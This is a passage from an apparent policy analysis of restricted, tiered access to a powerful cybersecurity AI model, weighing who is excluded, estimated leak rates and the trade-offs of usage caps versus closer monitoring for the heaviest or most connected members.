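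OpenAI said that this kind of government approval shouldn't become the long-term default, and Anthropic called for a transparent process and for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would reduce favouritism, but somebody would still have to decide which applicants qualify. An advantage of uniform restriction is that nobody has to make that decision.

Another objection is that tiers exclude most of the people they are supposed to help. Korman pointed out that lifting the June order would still have left most defenders without the full capabilities of Mythos, because Project Glasswing was so exclusive. An article in Lawfare argues that neither Anthropic's small group nor OpenAI's broader programme has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most.

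Supporters can reply that outsiders benefit from members' work. Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and a fix to their software protects people who have never heard of the programme. This reply is strong for phones and browsers, but weaker for a water company that runs unusual control software or a government agency with its own programs. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say only the federal government is in a position to secure software it developed for its own use, and they recommend a parallel effort to find and fix flaws in that software.

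The break-even example leaves this objection out because it holds total use fixed, which assumes that members do all the work excluded defenders would have done. Suppose instead that the tier handles only 700,000 requests, of which 1% leak. It then produces about 1,750 harmful requests, compared with 5,000 under permissive safeguards for everyone, but it also loses about 297,000 useful requests. The tier is then the better choice only if a harmful request does at least 91 times as much damage as a useful one does good. That may well be true of working exploits for power stations, but probably not of routine bug-hunting.

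### Limits on the heaviest or most connected members

A developer could keep the tier but apply stricter limits or closer monitoring to the members who use the model most, or who connect it to the most people and systems. This looks attractive because, in the epidemic research, immunising a very small number of highly active people did more than immunising many people at random.

The benefit would be similar only if heavy accounts leak more. Suppose that in the earlier example they leak 8% of their requests while light accounts leak 1%. The tier then does worse than giving everyone permissive safeguards. The developer could monitor heavy accounts closely enough to halve their leak rate, or halve the number of requests they may make.

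| Policy for heavy accounts | Leaked requests | Harmful requests | Useful requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 28,900 | 6,270 | – |
| Monitoring that halves their leak rate | 18,100 | 4,110 | None |
| A cap that halves their use | 18,100 | 4,040 | 133,000 |

Either the cap or monitoring makes the tier better than permissive safeguards, which let through 5,000 harmful requests. But the cap also prevents about 60 useful requests for each harmful one. Monitoring instead costs money and reduces privacy. Anthropic says that keeping Fable users' data for 30 days does real harm to its relationship with customers.

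A cap may do even more harm than the table suggests, because the last requests in a long investigation can be the most valuable. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, while a group that shared information found 266 using 27 million. The group found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times as many tokens. Much of the improvement presumably came from sharing information, so more tokens alone might not have helped the separate agents as much. Still, a cap of 6.5 million tokens would have stopped the group after about a quarter of the tokens it used.

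No developer appears to have published results from special limits on the members who use its models most. A sensible design might base each member's limit on its normal usage and require a named person to approve any large increase. A security company could then run its agents day and night, but a thief would need approval to make half a million extra calls.

Highly connected members pose a different problem. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that a tier becomes a valuable target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation. A security provider with hundreds of clients and suppliers gives attackers many ways in. But such providers are also the most likely to bring the benefits of a restricted model to a small hospital that could never run it itself. Excluding them would make the tier safer but leave more defenders without help.

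Offering those clients only a managed service, without access to the model, would do less damage than limiting their number. The provider remains an attractive target, so the developer has good reason to check its security more often than a freelancer's, even if the freelancer uses the model more.
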